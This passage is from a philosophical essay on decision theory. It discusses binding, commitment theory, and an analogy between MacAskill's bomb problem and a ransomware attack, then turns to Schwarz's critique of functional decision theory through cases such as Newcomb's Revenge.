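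It is also unclear whether someone who has bound herself is still making a choice. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, compares her to an automaton, blindly carrying out the decision she made when she bound herself. So he accepts that a rational agent might end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but denies that she could rationally decide to.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, says that when you decide to do something next week, you will still be in rational control when the time comes, and your earlier decision will have authority over you. It doesn't set off a mechanism that forces you to act. If the reader of the bomb note is like Schwarz's automaton, we can't call her taking Left irrational, because she isn't choosing. If she is like Ferrero's agent, she could still take Right, and anyone who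 says she shouldn't has to explain why an earlier decision matters more than her life.

Meacham draws a related distinction between two ways binding might work. It might give you an extra option, as if you could set a machine to take Left for you whatever you wanted when the time came, or it might give you extra willpower. An extra option can help a CDT or EDT agent, but extra willpower can't, because an agent who uses it to act against her theory is no longer following that theory.

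Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne thought that Eve's misfortune shows how useful it is to be able to bind yourself, and doesn't count against standard decision theory. Meacham rejects the general form of this claim, which he calls the Binding Principle. Under that principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if the theory gives it only for agents who can't bind themselves.

If the principle were true, it would excuse EDT for losing $100 in the bomb problem but might not excuse CDT. An EDT agent who could bind herself to Left would do so at any time before reading the note, while a CDT agent would do so only before the prediction. Meacham makes the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor predicts before the agent is born. There, even a CDT agent who can bind herself will take both boxes and get only $1,000.

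He also considers cohesive decision theory, which tells you to do what you would have bound yourself to do, whether or not you ever had the chance. It is the closest of these older views to UDT. Its evidential form implies that you should take Left, but its causal form implies this only if the moment at which you would have bound yourself came before the prediction.

| View | Rational act if you had planned to take Left | Rational act if you had made no plan |
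|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Right | Right |
| Gauthier's later view | Right | Right |
| McClennen | Left | Right |
| Gauthier's earlier view | Left | Unclear |
| Cohesive decision theory (evidential) | Left | Left |

Only the last view clearly tells someone to take Left if she had never thought about such problems before she found the note.

### The ransomware attacker

In July 2026, Armstrong compared the bomb problem to a ransomware attack. Before deciding whether to encrypt a company's data, a criminal predicts whether the company would pay to have it restored. If he expects it to pay, he attacks and leaves a note; otherwise, he does not attack. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing to taking Left.

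To make the comparison work, Armstrong adds that the attacker also loses if the company refuses, because he has wasted his effort and attracted the police. Otherwise he might as well attack everybody, and a policy of refusing wouldn't protect anyone. MacAskill's predictor needs no such motive, because MacAskill tells us what rule she follows.

We can use more realistic numbers than a trillion trillion. Suppose the ransom is $100,000, the data is worth $1 million, and the attacker is wrong about 5% of companies. A company with a policy of refusing loses

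5% × $1,000,000 = $50,000

on average, while a company with a policy of paying loses

95% × $100,000 = $95,000.

Refusing is the better policy, even though one in 20 companies that adopt it finds its data encrypted and loses $1 million when it could have paid $100,000. Armstrong says the same about the FDT agent who burns. She dies because she follows a policy that nearly always works, and game theorists are used to strategies that lose in one branch of a game to gain in the others. He concludes that critics of FDT are judging that one branch, while its defenders are judging the whole policy. He doesn't think we can tell which of them is correct by appealing to the word "rational".

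The comparison makes Left look less bizarre, but some of the appeal of refusing to pay comes from features that MacAskill removed from the bomb problem. A company that refuses may discourage the next attacker, and it keeps money away from criminals. In a case that matched the bomb problem, the company would never face another attack, and the attacker would have died before anyone could reply to his note. Many people who admire companies for refusing would probably tell this one to pay.

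Now suppose the company never had a policy, because nobody there had thought about ransomware until the note appeared on their screens. It can't regard losing its data as the downside of a policy that has served it well. It might wish it had been the sort of company that refuses, but refusing now won't change how the attacker saw it before the attack, and Armstrong's comparison gives it no further reason to refuse.

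A commenter under Armstrong's post thinks CDT and FDT don't really conflict. On this view, CDT is about which decision is rational in the situation you are in, FDT is about which policy is rational overall, and a rational policy sometimes requires irrational decisions. This view is consistent and close to MacAskill's. But the reader of the note can take only one box. If FDT merely describes the policy that would have been best to have, it doesn't imply that she should take Left, and it is no longer a rival to CDT. If it does imply that she should take Left, the two theories conflict.

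### Keeping a commitment you should have made

The July 2026 post on commitment theory tries to keep FDT's advice while giving up the claim that following it is rational. It starts with a blackmail case in which Omega threatens to reveal something embarrassing about you unless you pay $100, but would not have made the threat if he had expected you to refuse. Everybody agrees that you should commit yourself in advance to refusing, if you can. The post extends this to a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to, and says that everyone should make it as soon as possible.

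Someone who has made the great commitment acts like an FDT agent. In the post's story, a character who made it long ago finds the bomb, panics, cries, and reaches for the Right box, but can't bring herself to touch it. She decides that there is honour in being loyal to her past self, and takes Left. The post presents this loyalty as a way of acting correctly that has nothing to do with decision theory. Its author doesn't prefer this account of FDT, and thinks it fails in the end because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

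The story makes it easier to imagine a real person taking Left. But part of the character's motive is that she would hate herself for betraying her past self if she took Right. If she would mind that more than losing $9,999,900, the difference between the two outcomes at our usual prices, she has an ordinary reason to take Left, and CDT would also recommend it. If she would mind it less, her loyalty must give her a reason that doesn't depend on how she would feel.

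A reader who never made the commitment can't appeal to that loyalty, and her case is typical. Suppose one person in a million has made the commitment, and everyone else would take Right on seeing a bomb. The predictor almost never plants a bomb for someone who has made the commitment, but plants one for nearly everyone else. Only about one in 10³⁰ of the people who find a bomb will therefore have made the commitment.

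If the others find the bomb and then commit "as soon as possible", as the post advises, they will take Left and die. They would do better to take Right first. After that, nobody in MacAskill's story will ever predict them again, so they have no need to commit at all.

Under FDT, all these people should take Left, whatever they have or haven't promised themselves. Commitment theory can match that advice only if you should keep commitments you never made, which we don't usually believe. Suppose you win $1,000 in a raffle, and a friend with a losing ticket points out that you would have agreed yesterday to share any winnings. She may be right, since sharing would have reduced the risk for both of you, but you still don't owe her $500.

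A defender could say that nobody can foresee every problem she will face, so an agent who honours only the commitments she has actually made will sometimes lose out. That is a good reason to want to be someone who also honours the commitments she would have made if she had foreseen the problem. But it is again a reason to have a disposition, and someone who reads the note without having committed herself wants to know why she should act as though she had that disposition.

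The great commitment also has a problem with timing. The post calls it tautologically good, since it commits you to whatever it would have been good to commit to. But a commitment that would have been good before a prediction may be bad to make afterwards, as the CDT column in the table on binding shows. The author replies that humans needn't worry about this, because hardly anyone can have predicted them accurately enough before they made the commitment. That may be true in real life, but in the bomb problem a predictor who is now long dead has already made an extremely accurate prediction, so a CDT agent who hears about the great commitment only now would want to leave bombs out of it.

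### Does doing well make an act rational?

The same post reports that Schwarz calls FDT's advice in the bomb problem "insane", but his review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, came out before MacAskill published the problem. Schwarz uses the word for FDT's recommendations in three other cases: blackmail, the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

But his blackmail case is very similar to the bomb problem. You can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but sometimes gets it wrong, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should not pay, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is even relevant when you are already being blackmailed. He would presumably say the same to someone with a bomb in front of her. He grants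 that he can't prove his view from neutral premises, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove theirs either.

They would point to how well their agents do, but Schwarz thinks this depends on how you measure it. If you send 1,000 CDT agents and 1,000 FDT agents to MacAskill's predictor, the CDT agents will lose almost $100,000 in total, while the FDT agents will almost certainly lose nothing. If you hand a true bomb note to 1,000 agents of each kind, the CDT agents lose $100,000 and the FDT agents all die, at a cost of $10 billion. In a reply to a reader, Schwarz says he prefers the second kind of test, which compares agents in the same problem regardless of how they came to face it, but he admits he can't prove it is better.

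FDT agents don't always come out ahead, even by the first kind of test. Schwarz shows this with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. You can take an opaque box, or that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A demon has tried to find out what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected you to take both boxes there, and nothing if she expected you to take only the opaque one.

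Everyone, including FDT agents, should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon wasn't predicting what you would do in this problem.

| What you would do in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If you will face one of these problems and don't know which, it is better to be a one-boxer whenever the chance of facing the original is above about 50.03%. Schwarz doesn't think either problem is more far-fetched, so he doesn't think we can say in general which kind of person does better.

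We could do the same to the bomb problem by adding another predictor, who fines people $100 if she expects them to take Left when they see MacAskill's bomb. If you are as likely to meet her as to meet MacAskill's predictor, a policy of taking Left saves you nothing on average.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call these cases unfair. They claim that FDT does best only when the outcome depends on your behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and the vengeful demon rewards you for what you would do in a different one. The two demons do differ in this way, but Schwarz argues in his review that a causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since what you get depends partly on the contents of a box that you can't control. He grants that on one reading of "fair", FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks this reading is tailored to FDT.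 Bentham's Bulldog similarly complains that CDT agents get the most utility of the kind that their acts cause, EDT agents get the most by the evidential measure, and each side can declare its own measure the one that matters.

One reader of Newcomb's Revenge replied that vengeful demons are rare, while people constantly judge our character to decide whether to trust us. If so, one-boxers should do better in everyday life. Schwarz answered that this may follow if people care only about things like money or time in prison. But people also care about their integrity, doing the right thing and one another, and a CDT agent with those values can be just as trustworthy. In his earlier review, he had suggested that evolution could have solved the problem of blackmail this way, by giving us enough pride to prefer ruin to paying. Such an agent prefers not to pay, so her policy of refusing never requires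 her to act against her preferences.
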